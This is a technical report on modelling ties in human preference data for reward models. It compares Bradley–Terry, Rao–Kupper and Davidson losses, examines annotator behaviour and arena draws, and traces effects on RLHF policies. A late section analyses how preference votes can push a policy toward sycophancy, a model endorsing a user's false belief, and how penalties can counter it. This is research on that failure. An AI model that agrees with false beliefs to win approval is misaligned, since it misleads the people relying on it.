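Reward models for generated video are trained on human annotations that include ties, so they don't need the substitutes for tie labels that the language studies relied on. VideoReward (January 2025) uses the Rao–Kupper loss with $\theta = 5$, the same value as TDPO. SoliReward (December 2025) found that modelling all the ties did worse than keeping only those between two good videos. Two bad videos can fail in different ways without being equally bad, and a loss that pulls their rewards together would then train the model to treat them as equal when they aren't.

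## What a tie means, and when the tie model is also wrong

The corrections and losses described so far assume that judges call a tie because two rewards are close, and that they pick at random if forced to choose. But people also call ties for other reasons, and length or style may sway a forced choice. Estimating $\theta$ more accurately doesn't fix either problem.

### Five reasons to press one button

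Annotation schemes differ in what they count as a tie. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the tie label for responses that are "equally good or equally bad". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reserves it for equally good responses and adds a second label, "both bad / cannot judge".

| Reason for the tie | What makes it more likely | Does a threshold on the reward difference describe it? |
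|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | The rewards are the same | Yes |
| A difference too small to notice | The rewards are close | Yes, this is Rao and Kupper's case |
| Both bad | Both rewards are low | Only if the responses are about equally bad |
| Responses that cannot be compared | Each is better in a different respect | No |
| Lack of effort or knowledge | The judge or the prompt | No |

A judge who rejects both responses reacts to how low both rewards are, and the difference between the rewards can still be large. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Nvidia, gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that naming a winner was pointless. SoliReward's result with bad videos suggests that training on such pairs as ties may do harm.

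Some pairs involve a trade-off. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred each response on at least one criterion. A person who can't weigh truthfulness against naturalness may call a tie even though both differences are obvious. A threshold model treats that tie as evidence of a small difference. It also predicts that a large enough improvement to one response will break the tie, but making a response more natural may not help someone who can't decide how much naturalness matters.

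Ties from lack of effort are easier to analyze. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully before voting. Suppose a judge declares a tie with fixed probability $c$, regardless of the responses, and otherwise follows BT. Dropping the ties then recovers the true strength exactly. Splitting them gives a vote share of $(1-c)\,\sigma(\Delta)+c/2$, which cannot exceed $1-c/2$. With $c = 0.1$, BT can't learn a strength above 2.94, however much better one response is (own derivation).

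When researchers infer ties from equal scores, as Guo and colleagues did with UltraFeedback, a coarse scale can also produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. It then compared pairs directly, with a tie still allowed. On 3,662 tied pairs for which the reference had a preference, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. In most of these ties, therefore, the judge could detect a difference that its scores did not show.

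Language models also call fewer ties than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of single-turn queries as ties, including cases where both responses were poor. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, human annotators called a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of pairs, and the language models tested predicted ties far less often than people across the five criteria. The 0.5% and 2% tie rates that Liu and colleagues got from language models are therefore a poor guide to human thresholds. A rate of 13.8% requires a $\theta$ of at least 1.32, though at that minimum BT would shrink small strengths by only 2% (own calculation).

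### Draws between chatbots

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw shows that two chatbots are equally good. They used three sets of public votes: LMArena, with 106,000 battles between 55 text models; SearchArena, with 24,000 battles between 13 search agents; and VisionArena, with 30,000 battles between 17 models that accept images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws.

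They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They tested four systems: Elo, Glicko-2 (a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is), an online version of BT, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live. They ran two versions of each system, one in which draws changed the ratings as usual and one in which draws left the ratings unchanged but still counted in the test.

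Ignoring draws raised average accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for BT, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. For example, Elo's accuracy on SearchArena rose from 43.94% to 45.03%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so having fewer updates doesn't explain the result.

This is evidence against treating a draw as half a win, as Elo and the online BT system do, but weaker evidence against tie models. Davidson's model also implies that BT should ignore draws. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems whose model has a draw threshold, gained least from ignoring draws, and its gain on SearchArena was negligible (46.86% to 46.90%).

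To find what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 LMArena queries for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. Most other scores made no significant difference. The gap between the two competing models' ratings also made little difference, except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely.

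Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and closeness in Chatbot Arena votes. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decided votes. The correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575. The choice of matchups may explain part of the disagreement, because Lee's data include many lopsided ones. In half of the pairs, the stronger model won at least 82% of decided votes.

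Both studies rate chatbots by averaging over many prompts, but a reward model scores individual responses. Neither study therefore measures what a reward model has to learn. For example, two chatbots of very different ability will both name the capital of France correctly, and a draw is the right label for those two answers even though the chatbots are not equally good.

A threshold on response rewards can produce the weak link that Tang and colleagues found. Suppose that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model with $\theta = 3$, and that the reward difference between two chatbots varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2. If the chatbots are equal on average, 32% of their battles are ties. If one is ahead by 1 on average, and so wins 69% of decided votes, ties fall only to 30%. For a single pair of responses, raising the reward difference from 0 to 1 lowers the tie rate by 8 points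 (own calculation).

The link between ties and easy and objective queries does carry over, and it suggests that ties depend on the prompt. Responses to such prompts may be closer in quality, or people may apply a different threshold for calling a tie. We can't distinguish these explanations from the votes.

### Forced choices between close responses

The coin-flip theorem assumes that a judge who sees a tie picks each response half the time. The most direct test of this assumption would let people call ties, then ask them to choose a winner in each tied pair, and check whether their choices depend on length, order or style. The human studies below are less direct because they measure choices across all pairs or infer ties from scores.

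Wang and colleagues removed the option "equally good" to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. They report that this worked, and that annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

Coin flips could also produce the 45.5% figure. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. If every annotator flipped a coin between the two "slightly better" options, this procedure would yield a preference for 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five (own derivation). So the figure doesn't show that forced choices contain real information about close pairs.

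The order of the responses may affect which one annotators prefer. In the same dataset, annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, or 56% to 44% of these slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest a recency effect but point out that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, and the separate helpfulness scores also lean towards the second response. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* instead chose the first response in 58% to 64% of decided judgments on every criterion except safety. These opposite results don't support a general rule about order.

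The evidence on length is more consistent. In *PRIMEAPE*, people favored the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators prefer longer responses until repetition becomes a problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators chose the outputs built to be better 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length. Those outputs were also longer, so the paper cautions that the association with length may not be a bias.

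A preference for length across all pairs doesn't show how people break ties, since a longer answer is often more complete. But length is easy to see, and people plausibly use it when nothing else separates two answers. Annotators are sometimes told to do this. In *Selective Context Preference Optimization*, they were to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied, although they could still call a tie.

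Labels from language models are even less likely to resemble independent coin flips. The five best judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested agreed with each other more than with people. In 57% of the cases where all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, the models picked a winner and the person saw a tie. This suggests that the models break ties in similar ways, so collecting labels from several of them wouldn't average out that tendency.

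### A tie-break that favors length

Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and the judges have $\theta = 5$. Each response wins one sixth of the votes outright, and the other two thirds are ties. If the judges must choose, and 70% of the ties go to the longer response, its share is

$$\tfrac16 + 0.7\cdot\tfrac23 = 0.633, \qquad \hat\Delta = \log\frac{0.633}{0.367} = 0.55$$

BT learns a preference of 0.55 where there is none. In general, if a share $b$ of the ties goes to the longer response, equal responses get

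$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{1+(2b-1)\,t_0}{1-(2b-1)\,t_0}$$

where $t_0$ is the tie rate at equal rewards. The error is zero only if $b = \tfrac12$ or there are no ties (own derivation).

Attenuation alone never changes which response in an isolated pair gets the higher reward, but a biased tie-break can. With the same 70–30 split, a response that is better by 1 gets a learned strength of 1.14 if it is longer and 0.10 if it is shorter. A shorter response that is better by less than about 0.85 gets the lower reward (own calculation).

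Correcting for attenuation makes this worse. The $\sigma(g)$ loss assumes fair coin flips, so it treats the 63–37 vote as a larger preference shrunk by those flips and returns 0.94 instead of 0.55 (own calculation). A developer who suspects a length bias should not apply that correction to forced choices.

Letting people record ties removes the bias that comes from making them break ties, whether the developer then models the ties, splits them or drops them. This may be the strongest practical argument for a tie button, and it holds even if the tie model is wrong. The button can't remove a preference for length that also affects people's choices when they see a clear difference. Whether that preference is a bias or part of the true reward is a separate question.

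### Thresholds that vary

Both tie models use one tie parameter for all judges and prompts. In *PRIMEAPE*, ties on overall quality ranged from 2.0% of pairs in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. The Urdu rate requires a $\theta$ of at least 2. With $\theta = 2$, the Hindi rate would require reward differences of about 4.3 in a typical pair (own calculation). Different thresholds for calling a tie are a more likely explanation, though the responses also differed between languages. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the data can't separate the effect of the language from that of the annotator.

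Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested the single threshold on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. With one tie parameter, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models fit almost equally well, with average losses per vote of 1.0095 and 1.0100, respectively. Over so many votes, even this small difference clearly favors Rao–Kupper if the votes are independent (own calculation).

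Neither model fits the ties well. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair of chatbots its own threshold, computed from a small set of numbers for each chatbot to avoid a free parameter for every pair. With 20 numbers per chatbot, the typical error in the Rao–Kupper model's tie counts fell from 103.5 votes to 16.8. The paper describes this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but the error fell by a factor of about six.

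They also fitted the models to 90% of the votes and tested them on the rest. The typical error in tie counts was 67.4 with a single threshold and 32.1 with ten numbers per chatbot, but it rose to 66.4 with twenty because the model overfitted. Using ten numbers didn't improve another measure of held-out error, which compares predicted with observed probabilities. The thresholds vary between pairs of chatbots, so they may stand in for variation between prompts or voters that the model leaves out.

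When annotators differ in how readily they declare ties, the average tie rate understates the attenuation from coin-flipped ties. BT returns a share $1-t_0^2$ of a small strength, so with several annotators the loss depends on the average of $t_0^2$, which is larger than the square of the average. Suppose half the annotators never declare ties and half have $\theta = 5$. Equal responses then tie a third of the time. BT would return 89% of a small strength if all annotators shared a single threshold with that tie rate, but it returns only 78% for this group (own derivation).

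When the tie threshold varies between prompts, it also distorts comparisons across them. If people apply no threshold to arithmetic questions and $\theta = 5$ to poems, BT learns a true preference strength of 1 correctly for the arithmetic questions but as 0.58 for the poems.

### Indifference and disagreement

An even vote can come from people who have no preference or from people with strong, opposing preferences. Suppose that 100 judges with $\theta = 5$ find two responses equal. In another group with the same $\theta$, half prefer the first response by 3 and half prefer the second by 3. Forced choices split 50–50 in both groups. With a tie button, 67% of the first group and 19% of the second call a tie, so the recorded ties distinguish the groups. BT, Rao–Kupper and Davidson still estimate a reward difference of zero for both groups (own calculation), so the distinction is missing from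 the fitted reward.

Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref, where annotators could call a tie, and 24% in HelpSteer2, where the researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings.

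Most of the disagreement didn't look like random error. In hand-checked samples, the researchers linked 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases to differences over how long or detailed a response should be. A case could have several causes. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of cases, and mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Modelling these votes as coin flips would treat stable differences in taste as noise.

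Zhang and colleagues also trained BT reward models and measured the probability that each model gave to whichever response it scored higher. On MultiPref, with majority labels, the average was 0.79 for pairs on which people agreed and 0.66 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Because the measure always uses the higher-scored response, it can't fall below 0.5, and random errors push it up. Still, 0.66 corresponds to a strength of about 0.7, which is large for an agreed tie. For diverging pairs, the average was about as high as for pairs on which people agreed.

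To address this, the researchers gave each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number, so that the model can learn how much people differ. This model separated diverging pairs from agreed preferences better than ordinary reward models did, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.16 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). Training such a model takes more information than which response won. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

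### When both models are wrong

A supporter of tie models can reply that BT is wrong too, and that a slightly wrong threshold may describe people better than no threshold. The table shows a test of this reply on two groups of judges who violate the Rao–Kupper model. Judges in both groups call equal responses a tie a third of the time, so a developer who matched that rate would choose $\theta = 2$. The true strength is 1 (own calculation).

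| Judges | BT, ties split | BT, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, $\theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half never tie, half have $\theta=5$ | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| All tie at random in a third of pairs | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The wrong tie model does better than splitting ties for both groups, which supports the reply. Dropping ties is slightly worse than the tie model for the first group and exactly right for the second. The best treatment therefore depends on why people call ties, and a tie model has to beat both splitting ties and dropping them.

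A test on real votes would need recorded ties, with separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't tell". The test would compare BT with split ties, BT with dropped ties, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, all trained on the same pairs, with the tie parameters estimated from the data. Ameli and colleagues warn that the likelihoods of BT and tie models aren't directly comparable, because BT predicts two outcomes and tie models predict three. Fitting a tie threshold to each trained BT model on separate data would solve this, since every model would then give probabilities for all three outcomes.

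The test should use new prompts and new annotators, and score predictions separately for close and lopsided pairs, because accuracy alone can't show whether the predicted preferences are too strong or too weak. Collecting several votes per pair would show whether an even split comes from indifference or disagreement. Having a second group of annotators judge the same pairs without a tie option would provide the missing test of whether people choose between tied responses at random.

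## Whether distorted preference strengths matter for the trained policy

BT orders an isolated pair of responses correctly even when it gets the strength of the preference wrong. Since a reward model is meant to tell better responses from worse ones, a developer could ignore the attenuation described above. Whether the correct order is enough depends on how the developer uses the reward.

### When the order is enough

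Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, make this objection formally. They argue that a learned reward $\hat r$ only has to put any two responses in the same order as the true reward $r$:

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2) > 0$$

They call this property *order consistency*, which means that $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of $r$. Such a function may change the predicted vote shares, but they argue that it doesn't change the result of optimization.

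The argument holds for best-of-N selection, which draws $N$ responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Two reward models that rank the responses identically lead to the same selection. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, if no two responses have equal rewards, this selection multiplies the probability of each response by $N\,U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses with rewards no higher than that response's. Attenuation doesn't change $U$ if it preserves the ranking, but it may change the ranking when some responses are compared only through a chain of others.

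Sun and colleagues also allow for noisy labels, assuming that a labeler picks the better response with a probability that rises from one half towards one as the reward difference grows. Rao–Kupper judges satisfy this assumption if they break ties by coin flip, but not if they break them in favor of the longer response (own observation). However, the formal guarantee requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. At $\theta = 5$, even a perfect ranker would reach that figure only if the typical pair had a true strength above about 2.5 (own calculation), so the guarantee is of little use for data with many forced ties.

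Their experiments support the argument better than the guarantee does. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. These log-odds depend on which other responses it was compared with, so they don't estimate reward differences. With best-of-500 selection on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, the classifier generally led to better responses than BT did, but BT did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from another reward model with simulated noise and did not include ties.

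In these experiments, however, near-ties were still a problem. When Sun and colleagues built each pair from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the reward models often failed to improve on the base model. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a lot. They also found that two randomly drawn responses to a prompt differ about as little as these middle-ranked ones, so the problem probably affects ordinary datasets too. Close pairs do harm here because they contain little information about which response is better, and correcting for $\theta$ would not change that.

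### When the size matters too

Sun and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning because 12,000 experimental setups would have required too much computation. Their argument fails for reinforcement learning because the solution to KL-regularized training multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\hat\Delta/\beta}$, which depends on the learned preference strength $\hat\Delta$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a true strength of 1, this factor should be 7.4. If ties are labelled by coin flip at $\theta = 5$, BT learns a strength of 0.58 and the factor is only 3.2.

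Part of this error is harmless. If BT shrank every strength to the same fraction, a developer could multiply $\beta$ by that fraction and get exactly the intended policy. Developers tune $\beta$ anyway, so they might make this correction without knowing it. But at $\theta = 5$, BT keeps 0.58 of a strength of 1 and 0.77 of a strength of 4. If the intended $\beta$ is 0.5, reproducing the intended odds would take a $\beta$ of 0.29 for the first pair and 0.39 for the second, so no single value corrects both.

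Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The reference policy hardly ever produces C. Labelers with $\theta = 5$ compared B and C only with A, so BT matches the results of both comparisons and learns rewards of 0 for A, 0.58 for B and 3.08 for C. The table shows how often each policy produces each response (own calculation).

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
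| Reference | 49.85% | 50.00% | 0.15% |
| True reward, $\beta=0.5$ | 5.8% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
| BT reward, $\beta=0.5$ | 17.7% | 56.9% | 25.4% |
| BT reward, $\beta=0.41$ | 9.3% | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| BT reward, $\beta=0.29$ | 0.7% | 5.6% | 93.6% |
| Best of 16, either reward | 0.0% | 97.6% | 2.4% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, training on the true reward makes B less common, and training on the BT reward makes it more common, although both rewards rank the responses identically. Shapira and colleagues show that a kind of response becomes more common exactly when its average value of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is higher than the average for all other responses (their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here). Under the true reward, the average is 7.4 for B and 9.9 for the other responses. Under the BT reward, it is 3.2 for B and 2.4 for the others. The exponential gives rare, very high rewards a lot of influence,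 and attenuation removes more reward from C than from B.

Tuning $\beta$ corrects most of the error in this example. At $\beta = 0.41$, C has its target share and the other two shares are within four percentage points of theirs. A developer can't calculate this value without the true rewards, but could get near it by testing policies trained with several values of $\beta$.

However, the same $\beta$ must be used for every prompt. In the earlier example of poems and arithmetic, a strength of 1 requires $\beta = 0.29$ on the poems and 0.5 on the arithmetic (own calculation). When ties are rare on all prompts, almost no correction is needed.

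Some training methods rescale the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO; Shao et al., 2024) divides the rewards for a group of responses to one prompt by their standard deviation. This cancels any attenuation that is uniform within the prompt, but it also magnifies small, arbitrary differences between equally good responses. GRPO may therefore be more sensitive to ties the reward model has not learned than to attenuation (own observation).

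Reinforcement learning runs show that a reward model's ranking accuracy doesn't settle how good the policy will be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and tested how well its scores predict a reward model's usefulness. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. The link was much weaker for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

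These runs don't isolate the effect of preference strengths, since the reward models differed in many other ways. Malik and colleagues found that the language model the reward model started from mattered more. Their policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different post-training, scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised the policy's average only to 54.5. They also cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that reward variance across a policy's own responses affects training. Attenuation lowers that variance, so it could slow learning at a fixed $\beta$, but no experiment here tests this.

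### Measuring strengths

Preference accuracy can't reveal attenuation, because it only checks the sign of $\hat\Delta$. RewardBench 2 includes a subset called Ties that looks at sizes as well. It has 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score is a weighted combination of two checks. First, every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one. Second, the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Measuring the margin from the worst correct answer to the best incorrect one, the second check is

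$$\min_{\text{correct}} \hat r - \max_{\text{incorrect}} \hat r \;>\; \max_{\text{correct}} \hat r - \min_{\text{correct}} \hat r$$

These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues reported in 2025, out of 100.

| Model | Average of six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (language model as judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
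| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (language model as judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The third and fourth models have nearly the same average but differ by 21 points on Ties. If each of the 102 prompts were scored pass or fail, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise (own calculation).

A reward model doesn't need a tie loss to do well. Malik and colleagues trained BT reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets, separately and together. The best models trained on a single dataset scored 62.4 and 56.0 on Ties, while the best model trained on both scored 87.6. With enough varied comparisons, a BT model can apparently learn to treat equal answers alike.

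A good Ties score doesn't rule out attenuation, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the result of either check. The uneven Rao–Kupper distortion doesn't change the results either if BT learns $g(\Delta)$ for each difference, because $g$ is increasing and the larger of two differences therefore stays larger (own derivation). The subset does detect arbitrary preferences among equal answers, such as the huge preference strengths that Chen and colleagues' DPO model assigned to tied translations.

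A calibration test compares predicted with observed vote shares. A developer groups held-out pairs by $\hat\Delta$ and checks, for example, whether people choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time when $\hat\Delta$ is about 1. This test can miss the distortion, because BT fits the coin-flipped votes and so will also look calibrated on new ones. At a true strength of 1 and $\theta = 5$, BT predicts that the better response wins 64% of votes, and labelers forced to choose will pick it 64% of the time (own derivation).

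The test needs recorded ties. Suppose a developer has trained a Bradley–Terry (BT) reward model on forced choices, then collects new judgments that allow ties. If pairs with an estimated reward difference $\hat\Delta$ near zero tie two thirds of the time, the Rao–Kupper formula gives $\theta = 5$ (own calculation). The developer can then use the formula with this $\theta$ to predict how often the other pairs should tie.

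| True strength | BT strength | Ties predicted from the BT strength | Ties observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 35% | 19% |

Ties disappear faster than the Bradley-Terry strengths predict because the true differences are larger. Judges with varying thresholds could also cause a poor fit, so the mismatch would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that the strengths are attenuated.

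How often a reward model gives two responses the same score is not a reliable measure of whether its preference strengths are distorted. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He et al., 2026) tested nine video reward models on pairs that differ in a controlled way and found tie rates from 0% to 61%. The rate depended mostly on how finely each model scored. The model with the highest rate used only ten different scores and gave one of them to 40% of the videos. Excluding ties from the accuracy calculation, instead of counting them as errors, moved another model from seventh place to second.

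### Mismatches that θ can't fix

Shapira and colleagues describe preference models by their *link*, the curve that turns a reward difference into a vote share. BT's link is the logistic function. Some votes fit no link, but coin-flipped Rao–Kupper votes have the link $\sigma(g(\Delta))$, which is why the corrected loss can recover their rewards.

The paper gives an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses *a* and *b* agree with the user, and *c* and *d* correct the false belief. The reference policy produces the four responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper reports the vote for each pair and the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards, which are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281. Three of the pairs form a cycle. The last column is this report's own calculation.

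| Comparison | Actual vote for the first | Vote predicted by BT |
|---|---|---|
| *b* against *d* | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| *d* against *c* | 94.4% | 39.5% |
| *c* against *b* | 64.4% | 53.0% |

BT ranks *c* above *d*, although 94% of people prefer *d*. Adding a tie parameter cannot fix this, because Rao–Kupper and Davidson also give each response one number and predict that the response with the higher number wins more often than it loses. To match all three majorities, *b* would need a higher reward than *d*, *d* than *c*, and *c* than *b*, which is impossible (own derivation).

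Shapira and colleagues use the example to discuss *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The average log-odds for an agreeing response over a correcting one are 0.316, so the votes appear to favor agreement. But BT gives agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 lower than correcting ones, so light training would make the policy less sycophantic.

BT doesn't clearly have the wrong sign here. Agreeing responses win only 48% of the votes in an average comparison with a correcting one, and the log-odds are positive because of the lopsided vote for *b* over *d* (own calculation). The failure is clearer in the individual pairs. BT's predictions for agreeing against correcting responses are off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for the three responses A, M and C, whose coin-flipped votes no BT reward could match exactly.

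The example's votes are invented, but a mixed population can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. Take three equally large groups of BT judges. The first gives responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the second gives them 0, 4 and 2, and the third gives them 2, 0 and 4. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 59% of the vote. A single BT model fitted to the pooled votes gives all three responses the same reward (own calculation).

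Disagreement can also look like ties. As derived earlier, Rao–Kupper votes with ties broken by coin flip look the same as votes from judges who never see a tie but perceive the difference as $\alpha$ larger or smaller than it is, with equal probability. Forced choices on one pair can't show whether those shifts are lasting differences in taste, so a developer who corrects for ties could mistake real disagreement for indecision.

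### Doing without a reward scale

A developer could avoid wrong preference strengths by using only the ranking, replacing each reward with $\log U$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. KL-regularized training then multiplies each response's probability by a constant times $U^{1/\beta}$, which is best-of-N selection with $N = 1 + 1/\beta$ (own derivation). At $\beta = 0.5$ this is best of three. The policy no longer depends on $\theta$ as long as the ranking is right, but it also doesn't reflect how much better one response is than another. In the earlier example, the probability of the excellent response C would rise only from 0.15% to 0.45%.

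Another option is to keep the reward and correct the policy. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and they prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. A similar penalty could target length (own observation), but either way the developer must know about the bias in advance and be able to detect it reliably.

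A *general preference model* takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that people prefer the first, instead of giving each response a single reward, so it can represent a cycle. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed using such a model to train a policy by treating the task as a game. The solution is a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, the solution for the four responses above produces *b* 42% of the time, *c* 45% and *d* 13%. Maximizing the BT reward would always produce *c*, even though *d* beats *c* with 94% of the vote (own calculation). The game's solution is still sycophantic 42% of the time because it reflects the votes. Comparing 16 candidates with one another also takes 120 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 16.

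A general preference model trained on coin-flipped ties learns the same 64% vote as BT at a true strength of 1. This isn't an error for the game, because the payoff is the share of wins minus the share of losses, and a tie adds to neither. At $\theta = 5$, recorded ties give $35 - 7 = 28$ points and forced choices give $64 - 36 = 28$ (own calculation). Fair coin flips make the data noisier but don't change the payoff, so a developer who wants the policy to win comparisons and has no use for the underlying reward doesn't need to know $\theta$.
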